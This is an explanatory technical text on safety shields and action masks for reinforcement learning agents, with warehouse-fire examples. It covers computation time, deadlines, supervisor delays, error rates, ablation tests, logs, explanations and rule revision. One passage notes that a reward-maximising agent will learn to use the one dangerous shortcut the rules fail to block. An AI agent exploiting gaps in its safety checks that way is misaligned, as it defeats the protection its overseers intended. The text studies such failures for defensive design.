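The problem is the number of states. Each variable in the description of the state multiplies the number of rows in the table by the number of values it can take. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 rows, twenty make about a million, and thirty make about a billion. In the warehouse study, the three possible conditions of the 150 stations alone make

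$$3^{150} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{71}$$

states, and one more station would triple that number. The table also needs an entry for every action in each state.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues put the limit of the best current methods much lower, at environments with billions of states. Twenty stations with three possible conditions each already produce about 3.5 billion states. Designers can shrink the table by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination. However large the warehouse is, a table for the sealing rule needs only four rows, one for each combination of flammable or not and sealed or not. The table's growth becomes a problem when safety depends on many things at once, such as the positions of several moving vehicles.

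Coarser models also save space, but Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) note in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that simplified models can make a shield block more than it should. For instance, a shield that treats a whole aisle as one location would have to close the aisle whenever a vehicle is in it, even at the far end.

Large tables can also slow down decisions. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, lists significant delays from look-ups in a huge database among the drawbacks of offline shields. The 2022 experiments time the computation of shields but not these look-ups. A look-up in a table that fits in a computer's memory should take well under a millisecond, so the delay probably matters only for larger tables.

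### Using the time between decisions

*Online shielding* avoids the huge table by analysing only the states that the agent could reach soon. It relies on the fact that many agents don't decide continuously. A service robot that enters a corridor, to take Könighofer and colleagues' example, doesn't have to choose its next direction until it reaches the other end. The software uses that interval as follows:

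1. When the agent commits to a task, such as driving down the corridor, the software starts to model the next decision.
2. It works out where the other vehicles could be by the time the agent arrives.
3. For each action the agent could then take, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of an accident within a set number of steps, called the *horizon*.
4. When the agent arrives, the software blocks the actions that are too risky, and the agent chooses from the rest.

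If another vehicle acts in the meantime, the software can rule out some of the futures it considered and recalculate the accident probabilities. It can skip actions with an accident probability of zero, because they were safe whatever the other vehicle did.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake chooses a direction at crossings and must not collide with the other snake or itself. They timed 200 shield computations and reported the average and slowest times for a range of horizons.

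| Horizon | Average time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 steps | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 steps | More than 10 seconds | Minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the horizon, because each further crossing multiplies the number of possible futures. Making the snakes longer had only a small effect, although it greatly increases the number of states in the whole game, all of which an offline shield would have to handle. Könighofer and colleagues cite an offline shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute with a horizon of only 10 steps. They estimate that one with a horizon close to 30 would take days.

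Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent may reach its next decision before the shield has finished computing. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent can wait or do something else until the computation finishes. They also advise that the average time between decisions be longer than the average computing time.

That second condition is too weak for an emergency. With a horizon of 20 steps and intervals of 1.5 seconds, the averages would satisfy it, but a three-second computation would still finish 1.5 seconds late. A delay that is harmless in an empty corridor may do harm beside a fire. A fire can also break out halfway down the corridor. If the model didn't include that possibility, the software has to start again with only half the interval left.

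One solution is to calculate a short horizon first and then extend it while time remains. If the agent arrives early, the software can use the last horizon it completed. A shorter horizon misses more hazards, because an action that looks safe for ten steps may lead to a collision at the fifteenth. If even the shortest horizon is unfinished, the agent needs its fallback action.

The method doesn't suit an agent that decides at every moment, such as one that steers a car, because there is almost no time between decisions for the calculation and the number of possible futures grows too quickly. Additional moving vehicles also multiply the work, so the Snake times are a poor guide to how long the calculation would take in a crowded warehouse.

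### Training in fewer steps

Politowicz and colleagues compared agents trained with their hand-written rules as a screen to agents trained without one. In the pole-balancing task, the screened agent reached the best solution within 200 episodes, while the unscreened one had not reached it after 500. In lane keeping, the screened agent needed 40 episodes, and the unscreened agent struggled to find any solution. In the video game *Flappy Bird*, the screened agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unscreened one 1,750. The reduction was only 11%, but it saved more than 20 hours of computing.

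These cases favour the screen because Politowicz and colleagues assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. The rules therefore remove actions that the agent would have had to learn to avoid anyway. A rule that forbids a high-reward shortcut does not save the agent any learning time in this way.

Formal shields can also speed up learning. In the 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues describe a simulated delivery drone that has to avoid another drone. With a shield, it learned the task in a fraction of the time, mainly because the shield handled the difficult part. They warn that shields can also slow learning, because a strict shield may prevent the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy, and because experiencing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

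Faster learning doesn't always produce a better agent either. In the Snake experiments, a shield made training safer and increased the agents' reward throughout. Könighofer and colleagues then had the trained versions of one type of agent play 1,000 games each with a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 913 games, and those trained with one won between 906 and 925, so training with a shield made almost no difference as long as the agents played with one afterward. When they played without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870 games, while the others won between 698 and 776.

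Counts of steps or episodes also leave out the time the screen takes to run. The Snake agents in that comparison trained for 270,000 steps. A shield that took half a second per step would add 37.5 hours to that training, while a direct check that took 2 ms per step would add nine minutes. A fair comparison of training speed should report hours on the same computer as well as steps.

Shorter training helps staff when they change a rule and have to retrain the agent before using it again. Once the agent is in operation, training time doesn't affect how long its network takes to choose an action.

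### Waiting for a person

The screen saves waiting time only if it replaces a check that a person would otherwise have made, because an agent with no protection can also act without live approval. In the warehouse system, an operator is still asked to correct the list of emergency jobs, so the screen saves at most a second check on where each job goes in the schedule.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied an early form of live approval in *Trial without Error* (2018). A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions. A program then learned to imitate those blocks and took over, so the person didn't have to watch all of the training. The study doesn't show how long approval takes in an emergency such as a fire, which can't be paused while a person decides.

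Published measurements of that delay seem to be scarce. The participants in Kazantzidis and colleagues' robot trials answered within a few seconds, but they were already watching a small robot on a simple grid, and there was no emergency. A warehouse supervisor first has to notice the request and understand the situation. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) also lists time pressure, stress and the timing of decisions as factors that planners of human-agent teams have to consider.

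The wait also depends on how many other requests the supervisor has. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a request to its answer as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the number of requests the supervisor can answer per second and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per second. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that answering times vary widely. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds per request and one arrives every 20 seconds on average, the wait is 20 seconds. If one arrives every 12 seconds, it is 60 seconds. At one every 10 seconds, the queue grows without limit. An approval system that works well on a normal day can therefore collapse when several stations raise alarms together.

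Written rules can shorten the wait without replacing the supervisor. If requests arrive every 12 seconds and the rules settle half of them, the average wait falls from 60 seconds to 17. The remaining cases are probably harder, and if they take 15 seconds each instead of 10, the average wait is 40 seconds.

A person's approval also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which an AI system alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists. Those with access to the system gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement and did no better than those without it. People can also rely on AI too much, which *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among the risks of human–AI teams.

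The radiologists were not working against a spreading fire, so their results may not apply to people who are. Research on how people and AI systems make decisions together in emergencies is at an early stage. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (*Human Factors*, 2026) proposes a Relative Advantage Theory of these decisions, with initial evidence consistent with its core assumptions. Until there are better measurements, a designer should run drills with the actual supervisors and realistic numbers of simultaneous alarms, and record both delays and mistakes.

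### Setting a deadline and measuring against it

Whether a screen or a supervisor is fast enough depends on when the decision has to be ready. Designers can work backwards from the harm. Suppose a fire could reach the packing station in 40 seconds. This should be the shortest plausible time, not the average. The robot needs 30 seconds to seal the container and put up the barrier, or 12 seconds to carry out its fallback, which is to drive to the exit. The latest sensor reading may be 3 seconds old, and the designers want a margin of 5 seconds. The deadline is then

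$$D = T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{sensor}} - \max(T_{\text{action}}, T_{\text{fallback}}) - T_{\text{margin}} = 40 - 3 - 30 - 5 = 2 \text{ seconds}.$$

A screened choice that takes 4 ms easily meets this deadline, but a supervisor who needs 10 seconds would miss it, so the system should not wait for one. If the calculation gives a negative number, no software is fast enough, and the staff have to move the flammable goods, install the barrier permanently or give the robot an easier job.

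Designers should next measure the whole decision, from the sensor reading to the command that the robot receives. The rule check may be the smallest part. The software may also have to query the stock database, run the network, check the chosen action again and send the command over a wireless link. Designers should time all this on the computers that the warehouse will use, during a simulated emergency with many alarms, busy databases and failed sensors. The simulator's clock must keep running while the agent decides. Many simulators stop the clock until the agent answers, so the test would not show that a six-second decision takes up two time steps in the warehouse.

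An average decision time can hide late decisions. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 decisions take 4 ms, but the database stalls in the other ten and they take 3 seconds. The average is about 34 ms, well under a two-second deadline, yet 1% of decisions are late. At one decision every three seconds, a 30-minute emergency would include about six late ones. Designers should therefore report the share of late decisions, the slowest time, and the times within which 99% and 99.9% of decisions finish. They should also examine the slow cases individually, because if the database stalls only when smoke triggers hundreds of sensors, the late decisions will cluster when speed matters most.

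A small test can't rule out rare delays. If none of $n$ independent decisions is late, the true share of late decisions could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. After 200 decisions without a late one, as many as 1.5% could be late in operation. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the designers need about 3,000 decisions under emergency conditions, with none late. The slowest times in the Snake study may also understate rare delays, since the slowest of 200 computations may be much faster than the slowest of 20,000.

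Finally, the designers need a timer that runs separately from the agent, so that a stalled agent can't delay it. The timer starts when a decision is requested, because the formula for $D$ already allows for the age of the sensor reading. If no permitted action is ready after two seconds, the timer starts the fallback and the software discards any later answer, since the fire may have moved. The software also discards a supervisor's late answer, and it should never treat silence as approval. Staff should repeat the measurements whenever they add a rule, because one new database query can take longer than all the existing checks together.

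## Setting how strict the screen is and testing it

A screen can meet its deadline and still block the wrong actions. A stricter screen usually misses fewer hazards but blocks more safe actions, so designers have to decide how many false blocks they would accept to prevent one missed hazard. To make that choice sensibly, they need to measure how often the screen makes each error.

### Two errors and one threshold

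Suppose warehouse staff label 1,000 state-action pairs from simulated emergencies, and 100 of the pairs are unsafe. The screen blocks 180 pairs:

| | Blocked | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The screen misses 10% of hazards and blocks 10% of safe actions. Half of its blocks are false because the set contains nine times as many safe pairs as unsafe ones. Hazards are probably rarer in daily operation. If only 1% of candidate actions are unsafe, the same screen makes 99 false blocks for every 9 correct ones, so staff reviewing its record will find that 92% of the blocks were unnecessary.

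Most screens contain a number that designers can adjust, such as the distance from a fire at which a robot must leave, or the highest estimated risk allowed for an action. The figures below are invented, and the middle row is the screen from the example.

| Highest permitted risk | Hazards missed (of 100) | Safe actions blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 20 |
| 5% | 10 | 90 |
| 1% | 2 | 400 |

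Lowering the limit from 20% to 5% prevents 20 misses and adds 70 false blocks, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a false block. Lowering it again to 1% prevents only 8 more misses and adds 310 false blocks, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 39 times as harmful, as may well be the case for a fire near solvent.

False blocks also become more harmful as they accumulate, because each one leaves the agent with fewer alternatives. Suppose a state has four safe actions and the screen wrongly blocks each one independently. It would block all four in about 0.01% of such states at the middle setting and nearly 4% at the strictest. When all four are blocked, the robot has to use its fallback action.

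A miss rate of 10% sounds tolerable until the agent has to make many decisions. If an emergency involves 20 decisions with one hazard each, and the errors are independent, the chance that the screen misses at least one hazard is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

To reduce this to 5%, the designers would need a miss rate of about 0.26%. By the same $3/n$ rule as for late decisions, they would have to test nearly 1,200 unsafe pairs without a miss to be confident that the rate is that low.

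Errors are rarely independent, however, because they share causes. Suppose all ten missed pairs involved gas canisters, which the staff forgot when they wrote the rules, and that one emergency in ten involves only canisters. The screen then misses nothing in nine emergencies out of ten and misses all 20 hazards in the tenth. The average is still two misses per emergency, and the chance of at least one miss is only 10%, but the screen gives no protection in a canister fire. A mislabelled delivery or smoke over several cameras would also concentrate misses in a few emergencies. Designers should therefore report the miss rate for each type of emergency as well as the overall rate.

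An agent trained to maximise reward does not pick at random from the permitted actions. If the rules block every dangerous shortcut except one, and shortcuts earn high rewards, the agent will learn to use the one that is left. So the 88% is not necessarily too pessimistic, even though a missed hazard does harm only if the agent picks it.

### Risk over a whole emergency

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of a sequence of actions. If the limit is 1% per action, an agent that takes 20 actions at that limit faces a total risk of about 18%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that widely used probabilistic shields have this weakness. In one of its examples, taking either of two risky actions alone raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27%.

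Heck and colleagues prove that setting one limit for the whole run, the obvious remedy, has a drawback. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side one action leads to certain disaster. The designers accept a 50% chance of disaster, which is absurdly high but keeps the arithmetic simple. An agent that would take the disastrous action on only one side, whichever it is, meets the limit, but an agent that would take it on both sides always ends in disaster. Whether the action is acceptable on one side therefore depends on what the agent would do on the other.

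Now the agent is on the left and proposes the disastrous action. The shield has no record of what the agent would have done on the right. If it permits the action, it must block the one on the right in other runs, which interferes with an agent that would have been acceptable. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the other acceptable agent. So when designers accept some risk, no shield can both guarantee the limit in every case and leave every acceptable agent alone. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both if its model is correct.

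Heck and colleagues describe two compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that did not arise, and restricts the agent to the safest actions once the risk the agent has taken exceeds an allowance. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those situations and permits risks only after the agent has been cautious enough. Only the pessimistic shield guarantees that the agent stays within the overall limit. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as an ordinary shield with zero tolerance, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

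This is a reason to use absolute bans in a warehouse wherever the staff can tolerate them. If they have to accept some risk, the software should keep a running total of the risk taken during the emergency instead of checking each action against the same limit.

### What strict masks did in three business problems

Few experiments vary the strictness of a hand-written mask and measure the result. The clearest example is the electricity problem of Stappert and colleagues. The agent has to keep the load below 1.24 units all day, and the mask lets it use one of its three switch-offs only if the forecast load reaches a threshold. They trained an agent for a million steps at each threshold and tested it on 100 simulated days. The table gives the share of days on which each agent succeeded.

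| Typical forecast error | No mask, or a threshold of 0.20 to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

Without a mask the agent never succeeded, even with perfect forecasts. It receives its only reward at the end of the day, +1 for success and −1 for failure. An agent that wastes its three switch-offs in the morning gets −1 every time, so it has no successful day to learn from. A lenient mask doesn't help, because it still lets the agent waste its switch-offs. The strictest mask worked best in this problem.

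The table doesn't show where a mask becomes too strict, since the highest threshold tested was still below the load limit. But a strict threshold requires a good sensor, because forecast errors can make the mask block a necessary action. Suppose the true load in the next quarter-hour will be 1.30, so the agent must switch off the air conditioning. With a threshold of 1.20 and a typical error of 0.10, the forecast falls below the threshold 16% of the time, and the mask blocks the switch-off. With an error of 0.40, this happens 40% of the time.

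Stappert and colleagues also report no result for the rule without a learning agent. With perfect forecasts, "switch off whenever the forecast reaches 1.20" might solve every day by itself. The load curve was the same every day, and they seem to have trained only one agent per setting, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance variation in training.

In the paint shop, making the screen stricter by adding masks generally reduced the number of colour changes, though the masks were not essential. Stappert and colleagues tested storage buffers from 2×2 to 8×8 cars, with 5, 10 or 15 colours and ten random sequences of 100 cars for each buffer size. The benefit was almost negligible with the smallest buffer, but with the largest, the agent with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as the agent with none. Three of the four masks were very unlikely to do harm,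 because one excludes impossible moves and two enforce moves that Stappert and colleagues describe as provably optimal.

The inventory masks enforce a rule of thumb about how much to order, and their results depended on how good the rule was. The table gives the average cost per period.

| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least what the rule says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
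| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The masks lowered costs by 2% to 5% when a lost sale cost 4, but raised them by 3% to 16% when a lost sale cost 1. The rule of thumb gets closer to the best possible policy as lost sales become more expensive, so it is a poor guide when they are cheap.

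The number of permitted actions is a bad measure of strictness. The "close to the rule" mask permits at most three order sizes, while the other often permits nearly all eleven, yet the narrower mask did better in all four cases. It lets the agent order slightly less than the rule recommends, which the wider mask forbids. When lost sales cost little, ordering less is probably the best deviation from the rule. A designer who wants to loosen a mask should therefore find out which blocked actions are good before permitting more.

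### When a person chooses from the narrowed list

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* studies the reverse arrangement, in which a machine narrows the options and a person chooses. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games about a forest fire on a 10×10 grid. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square, and the rest of the fire may spread. The player tries to save as many squares as possible.

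A trained deep Q-network gives every burning square a value, which the software rescales so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose only squares whose value lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the values are 1, 0.94, 0.91, 0.6 and 0, a setting of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ leaves the first three. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the player has to take the machine's favourite, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ every burning square is available. (The software also adds a small random boost to the values, so that the results change smoothly with $\varepsilon$.)

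Players did best at settings between about 0.08 and 0.12, where they earned 29.65% more reward than players without help and 2.31% more than the network on its own. The reward is roughly the negative of the number of squares lost, so the first figure means they lost about 30% fewer squares. Narrow sets worked so well because the network was much better than unaided players, and most of the gain came from stopping people from making poor choices. The 2.31% gain over the network is the part that people added, and it may be slightly inflated because Straitouri and colleagues seem to have picked the best range from the same games they used to measure the gain.

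The general method also applies when a machine makes the choice. Designers can try several settings, measure the outcome at each, and expect the best one to lie somewhere between no choice and complete freedom. The study used one setting for every situation, but Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying it might work better. This is plausible for safety screens too, since the right limit for an empty aisle is probably wrong for a crowded one.

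The gain does not carry over to a machine, because it depended on players judging actions differently from how the network rated them. If the network chose from its own narrowed list, it would always take its highest-rated action, and $\varepsilon$ would make no difference. A hand-written mask instead helps a machine by adding information that the agent's Q-values lack.

The game also measured reward, not safety. The software ranks squares by their Q-values, so it could remove the only safe action if that action had a low value. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety. In a warehouse where a supervisor makes the final choice, the software should apply the safety rules before it narrows the list of actions. The designers would then have to repeat the experiment with their own staff under realistic time pressure, which need not be expensive, since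 the whole study cost £5,280.

### Comparing agents with and without the screen

To find out what a screen contributes, designers need to compare results with it on and off, varying this independently in training and in use. The warehouse study by Guo and colleagues lacks most of these comparisons.

| Screen in training | Screen in use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Shows how often an unscreened agent does something dangerous |
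| No | Yes | Shows whether staff can add the screen to a finished agent |
| Yes | No | Shows how far the agent depends on the screen |
| Yes | Yes | Shows how the complete system performs |

The third combination should be run only in a simulator. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues provide a good model for such tests in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with several kinds of runtime guard, and tested every agent with the guard on and off. The table shows results for one kind of guard and one learning algorithm.

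| Task | Penalty in training for triggering the guard | Success with the guard | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | With or without | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Many agents came to depend on the guard in the 2D docking task, but a designer who had tested only the pendulum would have concluded that agents don't. Dependence also varied among the docking agents. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the random seed, the number that determines an agent's starting weights and its random choices.

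The second combination in the plan can fail in another way. *FAITH* (2026), a study of a safety filter that learns from data, found that the agent earned less reward when its training ignored the filter's corrections, because it had not adapted to them.

Designers should add two comparisons to these four. The first is an agent trained without a screen but with a penalty for violations. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, this simple method was consistently among the best when they tested the agents without a screen. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator. The second is a random choice among the actions the rule permits. If this does as well as the trained agent, the warehouse doesn't need the agent.

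Testers should change one thing at a time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that performance on three control tasks fell without a shield, but the same test also removed the penalty for triggering the shield, so either change could have caused the drop.

Unequal conditions can distort the comparison even more. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found that in some, the safe agents had easier starting positions or only the safe method's settings had been tuned. In others, the ordinary agents had to continue learning after a crash that no real vehicle would survive. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

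Testing requires training agents from several random seeds. Suppose one training run in five produces an agent that behaves dangerously without its screen. A designer who trains one agent has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With five agents the chance falls to 33%, and with ten it falls to 11%. Hamilton and colleagues recommend at least five seeds and used ten. The results should include the worst agent as well as the average, because a warehouse will install one particular agent.

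### What to count, and how to make it fail

Each result needs both a count of violations and a measure of completed work, because either one alone can mislead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on a slippery grid with lava, either with no shield or with one that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%. The unshielded agents ended up with a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) tested several algorithms on a similar grid, and the one with the fewest mistakes had learned almost never to move.

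The test must define violations independently of the screen's rules. If it counts only broken rules, a screened agent will have zero violations by design, even if it sets fire to a rack of canisters. The simulator should record actual harm, such as a fire that reaches open solvent, using facts that the screen doesn't have.

To count false blocks, the designers can take a sample of blocked actions, copy the simulation at the moment of each block, carry out the action in the copy, and then let a cautious policy take over. They should repeat this several times from each state, because a dangerous action often ends well. They should first examine the blocks that changed the agent's choice, since the others only removed actions the agent would never have taken. If the screen blocks 500 actions in a drill but changes only 12 choices, they should start with those 12.

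The next step is to make conditions worse than the rule writers expected:

- *Unfamiliar emergencies.* Someone other than the rule writers should invent them, and the agent should not have trained on them. A gas leak would test whether rules about fire also cover gas.
- *Faulty sensors.* A sensor can give a wrong value, an old value or no value, and the test should include all three. Several sensors should also fail together, as they would in smoke.
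- *Empty permitted sets.* The designers should search for states in which the rules block everything, and check that the fallback starts and does no harm.

Random testing may miss the last kind of state, so a proof is better if the designers have a model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield *non-blocking* if it permits at least one action at the start and every permitted action leads only to states where it again permits at least one, however the uncertain parts of the model turn out. By induction, the agent never runs out of permitted actions. The proof covers only the states in the model.

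The designers should hide some of the test emergencies from the people who revise the rules. Once a team has rewritten a rule to pass a particular test, passing that test is only weak evidence that the rule will work in the next emergency.

### Recognising failures in the logs

For each decision, the log should contain the facts about the state and how old they are, all the candidate actions, the result of every rule for every candidate, the agent's Q-values or probabilities before the mask, the chosen action, and the version of the rules. Without the values before the mask, nobody can tell whether a block changed the agent's choice.

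| Failure | Typical signs in the log |
|---|---|
| A rule is missing | Harm or a near miss follows an action that passed every rule, and the recorded facts were correct |
| A record is wrong | The action passed, but another sensor or a later inspection contradicts a fact behind the decision |
| A rule is too strict | One rule repeatedly blocks the agent's first choice, and copies of the simulation end without harm |
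| The screen as a whole is too strict | Permitted sets shrink, completed work falls and the robot often uses its fallback |
| A sensor has failed | The number of blocks at one station suddenly jumps or drops to zero, or a reading stops changing |
| Rules conflict | Every candidate is blocked, by different rules |
| The agent depends on the screen | Its first choice before the mask is often a forbidden action |
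| The screen is not running | Decisions have no rule results attached |

Some of these signs can appear when nothing is wrong. An agent that has always trained with a mask may give forbidden actions high values because it has never tried them. This is harmless as long as the mask works, but staff can use those values to judge how much damage a failed mask would do. A sudden rise in blocks may also be correct, for example on the day a large delivery of solvent arrives.

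A rule that never blocks anything is easy to overlook. It might be unnecessary, or a mistake in its condition might make it always pass. The staff can find out by testing it on a state that it should block.

### Explaining why the screen blocked an action

A log helps only if people can understand it. For a hand-written rule, the software can display the rule and the fact that triggered it, such as "Leaving blocked: flammable goods present, container open." A shield computed from a model usually has only a table of permitted actions to show, without reasons.

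*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns such tables into explanations at three levels. It first sorts states into four groups. In a *safe* state every action is within the risk limit, and in a *critical* state only some are. In a *dangerous* state every action exceeds the limit, but no violation has happened yet. In an *unsafe* state a violation has happened.

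Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and the operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The first level of the explanation is a decision tree showing that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second is another tree, showing that only braking is permitted because nothing else is safe below 5 metres. The third shows what would happen if the car kept its speed. After one step it would be 2 metres from the obstacle, and it would then hit the obstacle within two more steps even if it braked.

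The trees are much smaller than the tables. For a three-lane motorway on which the car could change speed, the table had 232,216 entries and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. Splitting the shield into levels gave a first-level tree with 57 nodes and second-level trees with 45 on average. The first two levels reproduce the shield's decisions exactly. For the simplest motorway, a single tree had only seven nodes, so splitting it into levels gained little.

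How easy the trees are to follow depends largely on people supplying useful terms, such as "distance to the nearest vehicle", instead of only raw coordinates. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them. A tree with 57 nodes may suit an engineer reviewing the rules in an office, but it is unlikely to suit a supervisor during a fire.

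Explanations can also show when a block was a close call. In one example on a frozen lake, the shield forbids a move north because the risk of falling into a hole is at least 8%, above the 7.5% limit. A reviewer who sees those two numbers may question whether the risk estimate is accurate to within half a percentage point. But the explanation comes from the same model as the shield, so if the model lacks a hazard, the explanation tree will present the action as safe and give no sign of the omission.

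### Learning from overrides

A person can override the screen by permitting an action it blocked, which suggests a false block, or by stopping one it permitted, which suggests a missed hazard. Evidence on how well overrides identify bad rules seems to be scarce, but to make them usable, the log should record who intervened, which rule was involved, the reason they gave and what happened afterwards.

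Suppose staff override the sealing rule 40 times in a month, and 36 of those overrides involve solvent in closed steel drums. This is good evidence that the rule needs an exception for drums. The other four may have been mistakes by people in a hurry.

A good outcome after an override is weak evidence of safety. If leaving the drums unwrapped caused a fire one time in 20, there would still be a 16% chance that all 36 cases ended well. So the reviewers need not only a run of good outcomes but also a reason why the action is safe, such as a fire rating for the drums.

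The number of overrides can mislead as well. A rule with no overrides may be a good one, or the override button may be awkward to reach. If staff override a rule almost every time, they have probably stopped reading the warnings and will override correct blocks too. For the most serious hazards, the designers may decide not to allow overrides during operation.

### Revising the rules after an incident

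The most direct way to revise a screen is to block whatever caused the last accident. In Shperberg and colleagues' method, the software stores each catastrophic pair of state and action in a table, and no agent may take that action in that state again. In their experiments on the grid with lava, this was the only method that reliably learned the best policy when one agent trained alone. Ten agents that shared one table learned about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, because each agent could avoid repeating the others' accidents.

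The method works only if someone can tell which action was the mistake. Suppose a robot enters a dead-end aisle, drives down it for a minute and is then trapped by fire. Its last action before the harm was to drive forward, but by then every action led to the same result, so the mistake was entering the aisle. In the experiments, the software told the agents which actions were catastrophic. As substitutes, Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards to the last point at which the harm was avoidable, or having experts investigate, as they do after an aircraft accident.

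A table of exact cases also covers very little. An entry about solvent at station 12 with a fire at station 11 does not cover station 13. A learned model could generalise to similar cases, but it may block safe actions or let the agent repeat an old mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a learned model, and say that an investigation should ideally produce a rule for a whole family of mistakes. Warehouse staff can block the exact case the same day while they work out the general rule.

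They should then run the new rule on old logs and on the test emergencies before using it. This shows whether it would have prevented the incident, how many past actions it would have blocked, and whether it leaves any state without a permitted action. The last check has to include the existing rules, which may conflict with the new one.

Heck and colleagues build shields from logs by adding one permitted choice at a time, keeping each addition only if the overall risk stays within the limit. They prove that updating a shield during a run can be unsafe even if every version of the shield is safe. In the example with the left and right sides, a shield that updates immediately would permit the disastrous action on the left when the agent arrives there. In another run, starting from the original version, it would permit the one on the right. Each updated version permits only one of the two actions,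 but an agent that would take both is blocked on neither side. Their software therefore updates the shield only after a run has ended. The order of the additions also matters, since permitting convenient actions with minor risks can use up the allowed risk before a useful emergency action is considered.

Rules that staff revise only after accidents tend to become stricter over time. A missed hazard leads to an investigation, while a false block leaves a robot waiting and is seldom reported. New operating data won't correct this, because the agent never carries out a blocked action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a shield continuously from new data but has the same problem. The agent has to try actions outside the permitted set to learn that some of them are safe, and trying them is risky. In a warehouse, the agent should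 try them in the simulator. Every few months, staff could review the rules that most often changed the agent's choice, test the blocked actions in simulation, and loosen any rule that turns out to prevent nothing.

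## Screens in emergency dispatch, power grids and cyber defence

Researchers have built learning systems for several emergencies besides warehouse fires, including ambulance calls, voltage drops on a power grid and attacks on computer networks. In some of these systems, hard rules remove or replace the system's choices. In others, the safety rule only changes the reward, so the system can still break the rule. The researchers tested all of them in simulators or emulated networks, not in real emergencies.

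### Choosing which facility responds

*OPTIC-ER* (Tonwe, 2025) trains an agent to choose which facility should respond to an emergency in Rivers State, Nigeria. Most of the state's 184 mapped facilities are around the city of Port Harcourt, and the rural north has few. The agent handles one health, fire, security or transport incident at a time and picks one facility in less than a second.

The mask permits only facilities of the right type that a vehicle can reach by road. Tonwe wrote both rules. To check road access, the software uses a table of travel times that it computed in advance from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain.

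Tonwe tested the agent on 500 new incidents, of which only 197 had a solution. The table compares the agent with a rule that picks the nearest facility and with an agent that uses a standard neural network.

| Method | Chose the fastest facility | Average delay compared with the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIC-ER | 100% | 0 minutes |
| Nearest facility | 62.94% | 17.37 minutes |
| Standard network | 2.54% | 53.11 minutes |

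The percentages seem to refer to the 197 solvable incidents, since 62.94% is 124 out of 197 and 2.54% is 5 out of 197.

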